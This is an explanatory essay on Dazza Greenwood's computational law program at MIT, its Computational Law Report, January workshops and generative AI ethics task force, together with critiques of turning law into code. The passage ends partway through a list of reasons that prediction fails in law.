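# Dazza Greenwood's computational law program at MIT and the MIT Computational Law Report

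## What Greenwood means by computational law, and what the MIT program set out to do

Computational law is the study and building of law written as code or data and applied, at least in part, by automated systems. A familiar example is software that calculates a person's income tax. The lawyer Daniel "Dazza" Greenwood founded law.MIT.edu, a research program on the subject, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab. The program taught a short course each January and published the MIT Computational Law Report, now the Stanford Computational Law Report.

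Greenwood was legal counsel to the Massachusetts state government's information technology division. According to Stanford Law School's speaker biography, *Dazza Greenwood*, Greenwood has testified before the US House and Senate on electronic transactions law, the rules that decide when an electronic record or signature has legal force. Greenwood also founded CIVICS.com, a consultancy on legal technology and automated transactions, and has advised NASA and the UK Cabinet Office, among others. This background shows in the program, which gave contracts, identity and ownership records as much attention as statutes.

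### Three senses of the term, and one invented rule

People use "computational law" to mean at least three different things, and the MIT program covered all of them. To see how they differ, suppose a county pays $200 a month toward heating to any household with a monthly income below $2,000.

Law written as code is that same rule in a form a computer can execute: if income is less than 2,000, pay 200; otherwise pay 0. When a government publishes such a version, beside the ordinary text or in place of it, the field calls this rules as code. The translation takes one line, but the person who writes it has to settle matters that the English sentence leaves open. The sentence is clear that a household with exactly $2,000 gets nothing, but not whether income is counted before or after tax, or whether it is this month's or last month's.

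In automated law, software applies the rules instead of a person. Each month the county's software draws incomes from payroll records, runs the test and sends the money without a clerk opening the file. Automating these decisions is separate from publishing the code, since the county could use a private program that nobody outside has seen, or publish the code and still leave every decision to clerks.

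Studying law as data starts with the records a rule leaves behind, and doesn't require anyone to have written the rule as code. Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 past applications and finds 900 from households with incomes between $1,900 and $2,000, but only 300 from households between $2,000 and $2,100. People may be holding their earnings down to stay under the $2,000 limit, because a household earning $1,990 has $2,190 with the $200 benefit, and a $60 raise would leave it with $2,050, which is $140 less. But people over the limit may simply not bother to apply, and the researcher would have to rule that out.

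Work of this last sort usually analyzes text. SFI Press' *Law as Data*, a collection on the method, defines computational legal analysis by its use of legal texts as data. One of the MIT program's projects was AutoLAW, led by Robert Mahari, who was then training in both law and computing at Harvard and MIT. According to the project list *law.MIT.edu/research*, Mahari's team trained a language model on 530,000 examples of legal arguments from US federal court opinions. Given a new argument, the model had to find the passage from an earlier decision that would support it. In 96% of test cases, the right passage was among its first ten suggestions.

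### From computational legal science to the 2016 agenda

Greenwood first approached computational law through data. In 2014 Greenwood was running a Media Lab program under the name "computational legal science", a field that Fastcase's *Dazza Greenwood*, an award profile from a legal research company, describes as applying the ideas of computational social science to the law. Computational social science was still fairly new. David Lazer and colleagues, including the MIT professor Alex "Sandy" Pentland, had made the case for it in 2009, arguing that researchers could study human behaviour through the digital traces people leave, at a scale no survey could match. Greenwood treated law as another body of such traces.

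Greenwood paired computational law with "legal physics", his term for the social science of how legal matters move through space and time, together with related questions such as enforceability and the allocation of resources. The name resembles "social physics", Pentland's term for the quantitative study of how ideas and behaviour spread. It is less clear what the physics adds, since Greenwood's definition does not specify a quantity to measure or a regularity to test, though one can time a lawsuit from filing to judgment and see where it stalls. The 2014 program also involved building things from the beginning, and its public code repositories included ones for system rules and for legal agreements.

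About two years later, Greenwood wrote the fullest early statement of purpose, *MIT/law Purpose, Goals and Intended Outcomes*, with Jonathan Askin, who founded the technology law clinic at Brooklyn Law School. The document is undated but lists a summit on 5 and 6 May 2016 among its activities. They set out to modernise law "to maintain the social compact" and sorted the work under life, liberty and property, with a challenge and a legal response for each.

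Under life, the challenge was algorithmic systems that automate key decisions about resources, and the response was transparency, governance, accountability and a continued role for human beings. The invented heating benefit would fall here, since someone must answer for a refusal that software issued. Under liberty, the challenge was the tracking and control of people's data, activities and choices, and the response was private zones in which a person can read, communicate, choose and consent without anyone metering it. Property covered the valuing and exchange of digital assets over networks and blockchains (ledgers that many computers share). The law's job was to provide clear title, so that anyone could verify who has the right to use, change, transfer or destroy an asset.

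Greenwood and Askin marked large parts of the text "unstable draft", including all the intended outcomes and the list of activities. A fourth heading, happiness, had question marks where the challenge and the response should be. The parts they treated as settled are mostly about the law having to catch up with software that makes decisions, collects data and moves assets. Only one settled item, the plan to apply the methods of social physics to law, uses computation on the law itself. Automated legal services that anyone could reach, and a usable interface for finding, citing and commenting on all public laws, appear only among the draft outcomes. In 2016, the idea that law might itself run as a computer system was still tentative.

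### Law as an algorithm

Pentland took a bolder view in "A Perspective on Legal Algorithms", an essay for the Report. The MIT Media Lab summarises it as an examination of how law itself functions as an algorithm, and adds that the legal profession could turn from a cost centre and a source of friction into a place where new business starts. *How to Create a Social Contract for the Digital World* (2019), MIT IDE's account of a seminar Pentland gave, also compares laws to algorithms that codify and decide what is legal.

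An algorithm here is any series of steps that turns inputs into a result. Greenwood and Bryan Wilson, the Report's editor in chief, explained the field at an event called *Legal Tech Academy*, and the unsigned notes for it give the example of renewing a driving licence. The applicant brings certain documents, proves who they are and pays a fee, and the licence comes by post. These steps are an algorithm whether a clerk or a blockchain handles them.

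The useful point in the notes is that if law is an algorithm, people can tune it towards an outcome. To do that, they need stated goals, ways to measure them, auditing standards, and a way to adapt when the results surprise them. Calling law an algorithm is not much of a discovery by itself, because nearly any office routine is an algorithm in this loose sense.

Greenwood gave a talk called "What is Computational Law?" on 15 January 2019, which MIT's *2021 IAP Computational Law Workshop Course* (2021) lists among its earlier materials, next to Pentland's essay as general reading. The closest thing to a written definition from Greenwood's own teaching is the description of the course he and Wilson gave a year later. MIT's *Computational Law IAP Workshop 2020* (2020) emphasizes "the development and deployment of automated computational business and legal systems". It says algorithmic and adaptive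 methods were emerging in regulatory, adjudicative, fiduciary, contractual and other legal processes, which make up most of what lawyers do.

According to the same description, students are expected to identify the business, legal and technical layers of a system and fit them together. Other members of the program credit this framework to Greenwood. For the heating benefit, the business layer would cover who funds it and what it costs to run, the legal layer who qualifies and how they appeal, and the technical layer where the income figures come from. On this view, a project with correct code but no appeal process has failed.

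### The five Development Goals

By 2020 the program had also published five MIT Computational Law Development Goals. Christophe Bosquillon, a participant in the program's online group, worked through them that September after Greenwood asked which of the computer scientist Butler Lampson's principles for building systems would suit computational law. *Computational Law vs BWL Principles for Computer Systems* (Bosquillon, 2020) gives the goals as follows.

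1. Human-Centered Law. Computational law should empower individuals and improve access to justice, and anyone who optimises law with technology must optimise it for the needs of people and society. Bosquillon's example is an eviction tool. On 1 September 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered a nationwide pause on evictions, and by the next day a lab at Suffolk University's law school had built an app that helped tenants see whether they qualified and fill in the paperwork.
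2. Measurable Law. The thought behind this title runs through the program's other work: a law should come with a way to tell whether it is succeeding. For the heating benefit, that might be the number of homes that stay warm, and not the number of payments sent.
3. Law as Data. Statutes, judgments and contracts become material for statistical analysis, as in AutoLAW. Bosquillon warns that legal data sets are in practice "quite a mess", and borrows a checklist for good ones: available, complete, official, unmodified, accurate and structured.
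4. Universal Interoperability. Legal bodies should develop open standards and modular components, so that systems in different institutions and jurisdictions can work together.
5. Industry and Civic Partnerships. People from different professions have to design these systems jointly, and the legal profession needs educating for it.

The fourth goal is by far the most ambitious. It also requires a practical model of what counts as just, covering retributive, restorative and distributive justice among others, "that can be expressed computationally". Such a model is much harder to develop than a file format. Bosquillon pointed out that the hard part of any such system is writing the specification, and that who gets to write it, and for what purpose, is a political question before it is an engineering one. Bosquillon also concluded from the group's experiments that no project worked unless legal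 reasoning was included from the start.

### Genesereth's narrower definition

Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist at Stanford, uses the term much more narrowly. In *What is Computational Law?* (2021), written for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, he limits the field to getting computers to do legal reasoning. Its main use is in compliance systems, which assess, facilitate or enforce adherence to rules. The tax program TurboTax qualifies because it computes what users owe from their figures, but the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis do not, because a human specialist must still read and apply what they find.

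*The Legacy of Hammurabi* (Genesereth 2021), a lecture the Report published, shows how such a system works using logic programming, in which the author states definitions and rules and a general interpreter draws the conclusions. For example, the author might define officemates as people who share an office and state that managers and their subordinates may not be officemates. Given the facts that John manages Ken and that both sit in room 22, the interpreter reports a violation. It can also use the same rules to propose a room assignment that complies, and it can explain each answer to the user because it keeps the steps behind it. An ordinary program would need separate code for each of these tasks.

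Under Genesereth's test, the heating rule counts as computational law once a machine can apply it to a household without human help. The researcher's study of 10,000 applications does not count, and on a strict reading neither does AutoLAW, which gives a lawyer a relevant passage but does not make the argument. This definition has clearer limits than the MIT program's stated field, which runs from space law to music licensing. Genesereth expects computers to help draft and revise rules someday, but considers that a harder problem because it depends on knowing what people want and how to balance their interests.

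The MIT side kept the broad definition of computational law. Mahari's doctoral thesis, *Toward the computational transformation of legal theory and practice* (2025), which Pentland supervised, treats the field as a research discipline with three themes: the empirical study of legal systems, tools for practitioners, and new kinds of regulation that computing makes possible.

### The case for the broad version

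The best argument for going beyond compliance is that a machine can apply a bad rule perfectly. Pentland and Mahari made this argument in their 2022 essay "Legal Dynamism", using suspicious payment reports as their main example. US law requires banks to report transactions over $5,000 that seem connected to crime or out of character for the customer. Banks report too much because a bank that reports too little risks a penalty, while much of the burden of a needless report falls on the regulator. Software that automated this duty in Genesereth's sense would produce the same excess of reports faster, and it would not detect that the rule was working badly.

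Pentland and Mahari want a law to include its purpose and a test of whether it is achieving that purpose. A conventional speed limit lets drivers go up to 80 kilometres an hour. Their dynamic version has an objective (fewest accidents on this road), two measures (accidents per day and average journey time) and a permitted range (limits between 70 and 100). Within that range, the limit changes with conditions and the evidence. Their general method has five parts: set the goals, decide how to measure them, test the rule before launch, build it in modules so that faults can be traced and fixed, and keep auditing it.

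For suspicious payments, the first goal would be to catch criminal transactions. Secondary goals would be to limit needless reports and costs and to avoid bias against particular groups. One simple measure is the share of reports that lead investigators to a crime. After police break up a criminal organisation, its past transactions also show what the system should have flagged. A regulator, or perhaps a consortium of banks, must have the power to change the scheme when the results are poor.

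This was a proposal to pilot, with no trial results, and they were fairly open about its weak points. Launderers hide, so nobody knows how many criminal payments go unreported. Measures can also mislead. For example, the percentage of a population with access to banking doesn't show whether a minority is shut out altogether. Choosing and ranking the goals takes democratic debate, which data can't replace.

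They also concede that constantly changing speed limits would confuse drivers, and the heating benefit would have the same problem. If the county let its software move the income limit between $1,800 and $2,200 after each winter's results, a household on a steady $1,990 could qualify one year and lose $200 a month the next. Pentland and Mahari say the range of possible changes must be well defined and broadly agreed on before the system adjusts anything.

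## The Report, the workshops and the task force

Pentland's essay on legal algorithms and Genesereth's lecture on Hammurabi both appeared in the MIT Computational Law Report, an online publication that MIT announced in April 2019. Wilson was editor in chief and Greenwood was executive producer. Wilson told the journalist Jason Tashea, for *Reinventing the staid field of legal academic writing*, that MIT's lack of a law school helped because the editors could rethink legal publishing however they liked.

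In EY's podcast interview *How to navigate ethical considerations in the age of AI* (2024), Greenwood said that MIT had passed up chances to acquire a law school over the decades because it is an engineering school first. Greenwood had left legal practice partly out of frustration with how lawyers worked. Engineers on a large team could track every version of a file, but five lawyers on a conference call might spend the first 20 minutes working out which Word draft they were all reading.

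The Report came out in numbered releases, as software does, beginning on 6 December 2019. Its editors planned to use peer review, which is normal in the sciences but not in American law reviews, where students usually choose and edit the articles. The editorial board included computer scientists and designers as well as legal academics.

The MIT Report also accepted work other than text. The current rules of the Stanford Computational Law Report allow written pieces ranging from posts of under 1,000 words to articles of 7,500 or more, as well as video, audio, and software and data projects that other people can rerun. One software project in the MIT Report was OpenEDGAR, a free tool for analysing companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Computational Legal Studies lists it as a 2020 publication there, with a link to the code.

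*Software is Scholarship*, an article in the Report, argues that such work should count as academic output. It argues that software qualifies if it grows out of research, helps someone do research, or communicates a scholarly idea, and that building an application can make the idea more precise. As with the heating benefit, whoever writes the code has to settle details that prose can leave open.

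Everything in the Report carries a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it if they credit the source. A few months after the announcement, the Media Lab came under scrutiny for undisclosed financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein. Wilson told Tashea that the Report was based at a different MIT centre, Connection Science, and that its only donation had come from the information company Thomson Reuters, with no conditions. Tashea noticed that Thomson Reuters was not on Connection Science's published list of donors at the time.

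### Release 3.2

The release of 7 December 2021 gives a good idea of what the Report was like once it was established. In *Release Notes 3.2* (2021), Wilson describes its eight main pieces, three columns and a first-person account of misadventures in running cryptocurrency projects.

Several pieces were practical. Jerrold Soh explained how different language models might analyse briefs that ask the US Supreme Court to take a case. James Jose and Rachel Hendricks-Sturrup proposed a new way to share medical records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Andy Gu wrote a tutorial on using a computer to search the court decisions in Harvard's Caselaw Access Project.

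Gu's tutorial is relevant to a complaint Greenwood later made in the EY interview. Greenwood argued that people cannot have access to justice without access to the law itself, and that in the United States the usable, searchable version of the law is effectively in private hands. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they have a valid claim needs to check the cases it cites, which is hard without a subscription to a service such as Westlaw. Greenwood made this criticism despite the donation from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw.

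Other contributors to the release were more wary of software in law. Keith Porcaro examined what happens when courts use risk scores to help decide who stays in jail before trial, and Laurence Diver asked how legal language changes when it becomes code. Wilson gave both the same billing as Genesereth, whose lecture was the release's most confident piece about automating law.

Wilson also announced two changes to how the Report worked. A new collection called PreRelease let authors post a draft at a permanent address and link to it before official publication, much as scientists do with preprints. The editors also stopped accepting submissions that were only ideas. At the start they had no team and no queue of articles, so they would develop an idea with its author. By 2021 they had regular submissions and wanted a draft. They were advertising for another editor, the first job they had posted.

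People with only an idea could bring it to Idea Flow, a series of online discussions. Wilson gave Greenwood most of the credit for the series. The release notes list seven recent sessions, on subjects including competition law, the 2021 climate summit and Catala, a programming language for writing legislation as code.

In one Idea Flow session, Greenwood hosted Olga Mack, the head of a company that made contract negotiation software. Mack argued that records of past negotiations could answer questions that company lawyers usually settle by instinct, and the audience could ask questions and suggest research. Release 3.2 then carried Mack's column on the same subject, and another piece by Mack followed in January 2022. So Idea Flow led to writing for the Report, though in this case the author had a product to sell. The group involved was also fairly small. Mahari was a guest at another session,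 and Mack later helped present the January workshop.

The release notes contain no readership figures, and there is no known count of how often other scholars cite the Report. Digital Government Hub, an online library on public services, includes the Report's article on governing rules as code, but this single listing is limited evidence of the Report's reach.

### The move to Stanford

The Report now carries Stanford's name, and Stanford Law School's *Projects* page lists it as a current CodeX project. Stanford hosts the archive and takes submissions through an online form. No known announcement gives a date or reason for the change.

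The old name was probably still in use in 2024, because Digital Government Hub credits an article from that year to the MIT Computational Law Report. Stanford's copies of older articles are in web folders dated November 2025, so someone was moving files then. The people involved may have changed less than the name. According to Stanford's page, the publishers and editors are academics, researchers and practitioners affiliated with both law.MIT.edu and Stanford, and Greenwood's program had been working with CodeX since at least 2023.

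It is also unclear whether any new work has appeared since the move. Stanford sorts the archive into five collections. The fourth contains pieces dated from January 2022 to June 2023, when Askin and three co-authors published a paper on data intermediaries. A "release" is therefore closer to a volume added to over time than to a single issue.

### The January workshops

Greenwood's course in MIT's Independent Activities Period, the January break between semesters, covered a different subject nearly every year. In 2017 the preparatory events included a data challenge in legal analytics (finding patterns in legal records). According to MIT's *Computational Law Course* page for that year, the first day began with the basics of property, contract and agency law. Greenwood then lectured on "refactoring" the law for automated systems, a programming term for reorganising code without changing what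 it does. Students could also take part in an online mock trial.

By 2018 the sessions covered digital assets, contracts among many parties, and personal data. In 2019 much of the course dealt with music, which suited it well because one song can have many owners who are each due a small payment, and software can easily handle work that people find tedious. MIT's list of past sessions includes talks on how money moves through the music industry and on machine-readable languages for expressing usage rights. One working group took up smart contracts, programs that automatically carry out the terms of an agreement, for music licensing. Another asked how a bankruptcy court would treat holders of blockchain tokens.

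MIT's 2020 computational law course was free and open, with three days of recorded lectures and a final session for presentations, according to the *2020 IAP Computational Law Course Website* (2020). Students could choose between two kinds of project.

One was to write about how computational law might affect a subject of their choice, and slides counted as writing. The instructors suggested writing about what an international court based on computational law might be, a question Judge Wilfredo Martinez had raised in class.

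The other was to build a working legal app with an open-source tool such as Docassemble or community.lawyer. Docassemble lets an author write a series of questions and rules, shows a user the questions one screen at a time, and fills in a document from the answers. Wilson had already used it as the working example in a session that MIT (2019) recorded for the previous year's course. Suggested projects included an app that produces the papers for setting up a company and one that drafts a court pleading from the facts of a case. For the heating benefit, a student's app might take last month's pay, compare it with $2,000, and print either a completed application or an explanation of why the household doesn't qualify.

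Either way, students made a short slide deck and a pitch video of no more than five minutes. Those who built an app could earn extra credit by submitting their code to the course's public repository, using the procedure programmers use to propose changes to shared software. The assignment was reasonably small for a course of a few days, and it required law students to write rules that worked as code and programmers to check that the rules were correct.

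Because of the pandemic, the 2021 course ran online as four one-hour Friday sessions. One covered how people could prove they owned their homes after a disaster. By January 2024 the workshop had shrunk to one online afternoon, and all nine presentations on the agenda that MIT (2024) published were about generative AI. Leonard Park, a lawyer and product manager, proposed testing whether a chatbot does better legal work when the user offers it a tip or threatens it.

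Brian Ulicny's talks show the change of subject most clearly. Ulicny opened the 2020 course with a talk on tax as a computational legal system, and in 2024 spoke on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. The model is supposed to base its answer on those documents, but when Ulicny tested this with questions about US defence contracting rules, the models tended to answer from what they had learned in training. Training both the search step and the answering step on the task improved the results considerably. Genesereth's logic programs would not need such a test because they record their steps.

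The latest known workshop was held on 29 January 2024. The course pages do not give enrolment figures or the number of finished projects. The lectures were free and many are still online, so they may have reached people well beyond MIT, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Seven duties for lawyers who use generative AI

The program's most visible effect on legal practice came from a short document about lawyers' ethics. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Greenwood began trying it on legal tasks and looked for guidance from bar associations. Greenwood reports finding almost none, and considered the general literature on AI ethics too abstract to use. Greenwood therefore convened and chaired the MIT Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law.

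Accounts of the task force's origin differ. ILTA (2023), a legal technology association's magazine, attributes it to events such as Mata v. Avianca, in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. But Greenwood recalls putting out a first version in about April 2023, before the case became widely known in late May. *A Supervisory AI Agents Approach to Responsible Use of GenAI* (2025), the company Norm Ai's account of its research with CodeX, traces the idea to a brainstorm at a Stanford workshop.

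The members started from the duties that lawyers already have and asked how each applies to AI. Version 0.2, dated 2 June 2023, lists seven:

1. Confidentiality toward the client.
2. Fiduciary care, the diligence that a lawyer owes as someone legally bound to act in the client's interest.
3. Client notice and consent.
4. Competence in using and understanding AI applications.
5. Fiduciary loyalty to the client.
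6. Compliance with regulations, and respect for the rights of third parties.
7. Accountability and supervision, with human oversight of everything the AI is used for and everything it produces.

Each duty comes with a pair of examples, one that breaks it and one that keeps it. Without them, the duties are not much help to a lawyer with a deadline. Legal Tech Lab's *MIT's Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law* reproduces the pair for confidentiality. A lawyer breaks the duty by typing a client's secrets into a service whose terms allow the provider to share prompts or train models on them. A lawyer can keep it by anonymizing the information first, or by getting contractual safeguards and the client's consent.

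Jeff Saviano, the EY podcast's host and a member of the task force, recalled that three duties caused most of the argument. The hardest was notice and consent. The draft has an asterisk saying that consent may not always be required, and its example of a breach is a lawyer who uses AI in a way that would surprise the client and that the client would object to. What surprises clients changes over time. Greenwood remarked that a client in January 2023 might be very surprised to hear that a lawyer was using generative AI, while a client in January 2025 might be surprised if the lawyer wasn't. Saviano wanted lawyers to disclose their use of it more often than not. The surprise test is easy to remember, but lawyers have to guess how a client would react unless they tell the client.

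Greenwood went further than the draft on competence. The duty as written seems to apply to lawyers who use AI, but by February 2024 Greenwood was saying that a lawyer who can't use it is not even minimally competent to practise. Greenwood's evidence included a recent paper, "Better Call GPT", in which language models matched or outperformed lawyers on several tasks, though Greenwood conceded that its method was not airtight.

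The dispute over supervision was about whether an AI system is more like a junior colleague, whom lawyers supervise, or a word processor, which they don't. Greenwood answered that the duty to supervise, or something close to it, makes more sense the more steps a system takes without a person approving each one.

The task force published the draft early, with a feedback form, to get criticism. eDiscovery Today's *MIT Task Force Proposes Principles for Generative AI in Legal* (2023) announced an open forum on Zoom on 16 August and the task force's plans to continue as a joint task force with CodeX. A blog commentary, *MIT Task Force on Responsible Use of Generative AI for Law* (2023), objected that the duty of loyalty left out what a lawyer owes the court, and recommended involving more practising lawyers and working with the American Bar Association.

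Greenwood's group planned a version 0.3 involving more practising lawyers and more people from outside the United States. There is no sign that it came out. When Minnesota's bar association reprinted the seven duties in June 2024, the text still included the request for feedback on consent.

### What the bar associations took from the draft

California provides the best evidence of the MIT principles' influence. In November 2023 the state bar's ethics committee proposed guidance for lawyers on generative AI. The State Bar of California's *Recommendations from Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct* (2023) says the guidance was based "in part" on the principles. The board approved publication the same month. According to the Daily Journal's *Generative AI in legal practice*, no other regulator of lawyers had previously issued guidance on the subject. Greenwood was an advisory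 member of the working group that drafted the guidance, so the principles did not reach California independently of him.

The committee followed the MIT approach of applying existing duties, but it added several matters not covered by name in the seven MIT duties. For example, a lawyer may not bill by the hour for time that AI saved, and must check every AI-generated citation before filing it. The citation rule comes under candour to the court, which is roughly what the blog commentary had found missing.

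California's committee said that the three questions that had divided the task force needed further study: whether the rules should specifically require competence in generative AI, when lawyers must tell clients about it, and how to supervise software that makes its own decisions. For now, it advised lawyers to "consider" telling the client.

Minnesota's bar association was more complimentary about the task force's work but acted on it less. In *Implications of Large Language Models (LLMs) on the Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2024), its working group said it saw no need to redo that work, reprinted the seven duties, and left a future committee to consider whether Minnesota should adopt or adapt such guidance. The group's chair, Damien Riehl, had spoken at Greenwood's workshop five months earlier. The group also credited the MIT draft with shaping a document in Argentina, and Greenwood has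 mentioned receiving something from there, but neither gives details. No known study has examined whether the draft changed how lawyers work.

California has since replaced its 2023 guidance. In August 2025 the state's supreme court asked the bar to address agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little or no human involvement. The published text, *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers such systems. In the draft attached to the State Bar of California's *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (2026), the committee wrote that competence requires a lawyer to supervise "technological agents", and that more autonomy calls for more oversight. Greenwood had said much the same about supervision two years earlier. But the memo proposing the update does not mention the MIT principles, and the committee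 may well have reached its view independently.

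## The dispute over turning law into code

California's committee wants lawyers to watch software more closely the more it does on its own, which assumes that someone can check a result and disagree with it. Critics of computational law think disagreeing with a result becomes much harder when the law itself is software. Three of these critics, Mireille Hildebrandt, Laurence Diver and Pauline McBride, worked on the European research project COHUBICOL ("Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law").

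### Fixing one reading of a rule

The heating benefit as first stated depends on a number. Suppose the county adds the condition that the household must have "no other reasonable way" to heat its home. Legal theorists say a word like "reasonable" has open texture, meaning that nobody can fully settle in advance how it applies. A clerk can work with the condition as written, but a programmer has to replace it with something a computer can test. The programmer might list the alternatives that count as reasonable, such as a wood stove, or include any that costs less than $60 a month. The programmer could also have applicants tick yes or no, which leaves each household to define "reasonable" for itself.

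A sensible clerk would probably pay a household with a wood stove and a child with asthma. Software that uses the list would refuse, because its author didn't think about smoke. The author could add an exception for asthma, but the next applicant may be 85 and unable to carry logs.

Hildebrandt's main concern is who decides what a rule means. In the *Introductory Address* (2023) to a conference on computational law, Hildebrandt argues that an independent court must decide, because otherwise the legislature or the agency would be judge in its own case. The gap between a rule and its application protects people. The family can tell a judge that a smoky stove is not a reasonable way to heat this child's home, and the judge can agree without anyone amending the statute. If the code is the law, the stove is acceptable because it is on the list, and the family has no grounds to object.

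McBride draws on Hildebrandt's account of writing and print to give a historical reason for tying this protection to text. The argument appears in the introduction to McBride and Diver's *Research Study on Computational Law* (2024), COHUBICOL's final study. A printed rule reaches people far from its author in place and time, so they have to interpret it. They interpret it differently, and someone has to settle the disagreement. On this account, the right to contest a rule grew partly out of writing and print, and could weaken if the medium changed.

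Diver made a related argument in the MIT Report, in *Interpreting the Rule(s) of Code* (2021). Legalism is the attitude that citizens should follow rules without thinking too hard about what they mean. Diver calls the software version "computational legalism" and considers it far more extreme, since code is often opaque, takes effect at once and comes from private companies. A tenant can ignore a bad clause in a lease and argue about it later, but can't ignore an electronic lock. Diver does not reject code outright, but looks for more legitimate ways to produce it.

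The usual reply is that the code can stay subordinate to the legal text. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) cites a New Zealand report that took this position, on the grounds that courts would struggle to interpret or strike down a rule enacted as code. Wilson edited the MIT Computational Law Report, so this caution came from inside the program. Greenwood and Askin had already asked that people keep a role in automated decisions, and Mahari thought judges were unlikely to let AI decide a case.

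Ma and Wilson also distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, which people often confuse. Suppose the county's rule said that it pays "unless the household has a wood stove". Households without a stove get the money, but the rule doesn't make clear whether a household with one could still qualify on some other ground. The logician Layman Allen found this ambiguity in a US patent statute. Drafters usually create it by accident, and writing the rule as code forces them to notice it. But they often choose a word like "reasonable" because it is vague, and code would remove the vagueness they wanted.

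Ma and Wilson conclude that rules as code suits rules that are already close to arithmetic. Their main example is a 2020 regulation on charity raffles and similar games in New South Wales, which the government published for both people and machines. People using the online questionnaire enter yes-or-no answers and amounts, such as the takings and the value of the prizes.

Hildebrandt and the program disagree less about turning law into code than they first appear to. Hildebrandt reserves the term "computational law" for systems whose output has legal force, and thinks these have no future in constitutional democracies. But Hildebrandt also argues that code without legal force can change the law indirectly, because officials may defer to it and legislators may start to write only laws it can handle.

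I find this narrower objection harder to answer. The New South Wales government presents its website as a "single source of truth", and a charity that gets a no from an official website probably won't read the regulation. Researchers could measure how much this matters, for example by comparing how often people appeal refusals from clerks and from websites.

Giovanni Sileno, a computer scientist in Amsterdam, points out in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) that code is open to challenge too, because its author may have left out a relevant fact or translated the rule badly. Sileno would therefore build appeals into the system, so that courts could overrule a decision and have the software changed to match their ruling. If the family with the asthmatic child won, the county would have to pay them and also correct the list for everyone else. The paper is mainly conceptual, so it does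 not show how well such a system would work.

### Frozen rules, and who picks the measure

Hildebrandt also objects that the meaning of words keeps shifting while code is "stuck with the moment it was written". In a chapter title, Hildebrandt describes the danger as "freezing the future and scaling the past". For example, a coal fire was once a reasonable way to heat a home. A court could stop treating it as one without any change to the statute, but software would go on accepting it until someone edited its list of acceptable heating methods.

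Ordinary statutes also become outdated. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe how provisions in written legal codes become obsolete or unlawful over time, or accumulate until they barely make sense together. Pentland and Mahari open "Legal Dynamism" with Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should expire after nineteen years. Their dynamic laws are meant to adapt much sooner, and they suggest first testing a proposed law in a representative sample of communities that agreed to take part.

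This is a good answer to the charge that code freezes the law, since a county that reviews its list every winter can change it. But whoever picks the measure now has much of the power that used to belong to whoever wrote the rule. Pentland and Mahari want public support for the measures as well as the goals, but they would also accept letting a consortium of banks change the rules on suspicious payments.

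One measure they suggest is the share of reports that lead investigators to a crime. Suppose banks file 1,000 reports and 50 lead to a crime, for a score of 5%. If the banks then file only the 100 most blatant cases and 30 lead to a crime, the score rises to 30%. The banks have cut their paperwork by 90%, but 20 crimes they used to report now go unreported. Banks bear part of the cost of reporting, so a consortium of banks would have good reason to prefer this measure.

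Pentland and Mahari would use several measures, but someone still has to decide how much each one matters. Hildebrandt calls the risk "prioritizing what is countable over what counts". Even Pentland and Mahari's speed limit example has this problem, because accidents per day gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death, and average journey time leaves out the people who live beside the road.

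Conventional laws have goals too, and often nobody checks whether they meet them. Publishing the measure at least gives people something definite to object to. The proposal is weakest where Pentland and Mahari suggest that smart contracts could put new reporting rules into effect automatically, so people needn't watch for updates. This is convenient for the banks, but it also makes a bad change easier to miss. Pentland and Mahari list the safeguards needed for fair rulemaking among the open questions.

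### What AutoLAW predicts

*AutoLAW* (Mahari, 2021) avoids the problem of translating rules into code by learning from what judges have already written. Mahari started with 1.7 million US federal court opinions and found the places where a judge quotes an earlier case. The model was given about 300 characters on either side of the quotation, and as much again from the opinion's introduction and from its conclusion. It then had to pick the missing passage from a list of 5,000.

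Mahari kept 28,000 examples for testing. The right precedent was among the model's ten suggestions 96% of the time, and was its first suggestion about 73% of the time. Ten random picks would include the right one only 0.2% of the time, so the model had clearly learned how judges connect arguments to precedents.

The test was easier than a lawyer's real task in two ways. First, it used only the 5,000 passages judges quote most, which account for 19% of the passage citations Mahari counted. The model could not find the other 81%, so its success rate across all the citations would have been about 18%. Second, the words around each gap came from a judge who had already chosen the quotation, while a lawyer starting a brief has no such text.

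In a test closer to legal practice, Mahari also gave the model a few sentences from each of two admired legal briefs. Mahari judged seven of the ten suggestions for each brief to be relevant, though only four of the 20 were passages that the briefs had cited. The results are encouraging for so little input, but two briefs are a very small sample. A match doesn't show that the argument is sound, or that the earlier decision is still good law.

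Mahari expected lawyers to choose among the suggestions, but warned that if everyone relied on such tools, they would tend to cite the same familiar passages, which could entrench old biases and make legal change less likely. This is close to Hildebrandt's worry about scaling the past. Mahari also warned that people who couldn't afford a lawyer to check the results would be at a disadvantage.

AutoLAW (2021) used a small model that took 20 hours to train on a single graphics card. In 2024 Mahari, Pentland and two colleagues published LePaRD, a much larger collection of citations for the same task, which they found was still difficult.

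### Fagan on the limits of prediction

The Report continued to publish its critics after Porcaro and Diver. In September 2022 it published *The Un-Modeled World* (Fagan 2022), which makes a broader argument about prediction. Fagan takes two conditions for machine learning from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. A machine can learn only if there is a pattern to detect, and its predictions hold only for cases from the same source as the ones it learned from. Fagan gives three reasons why law often fails to meet these conditions.

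1. There may be too few cases. Fagan cites a rule of thumb that a machine needs 5,000 labelled examples per category to come near human performance, and notes that only 2,379 of the prisoners Wisconsin released in 2011 reoffended within three years. Some of the data can never exist. If judges always jail a certain type of defendant, nobody will learn what those people would have done if released.
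2. People react to rules. A dam that protects 2,000 families from floods may attract 200 more to the area. In the same way, the county's old records couldn't show how many households would get rid of their wood stoves once owning one cost them $200 a month.
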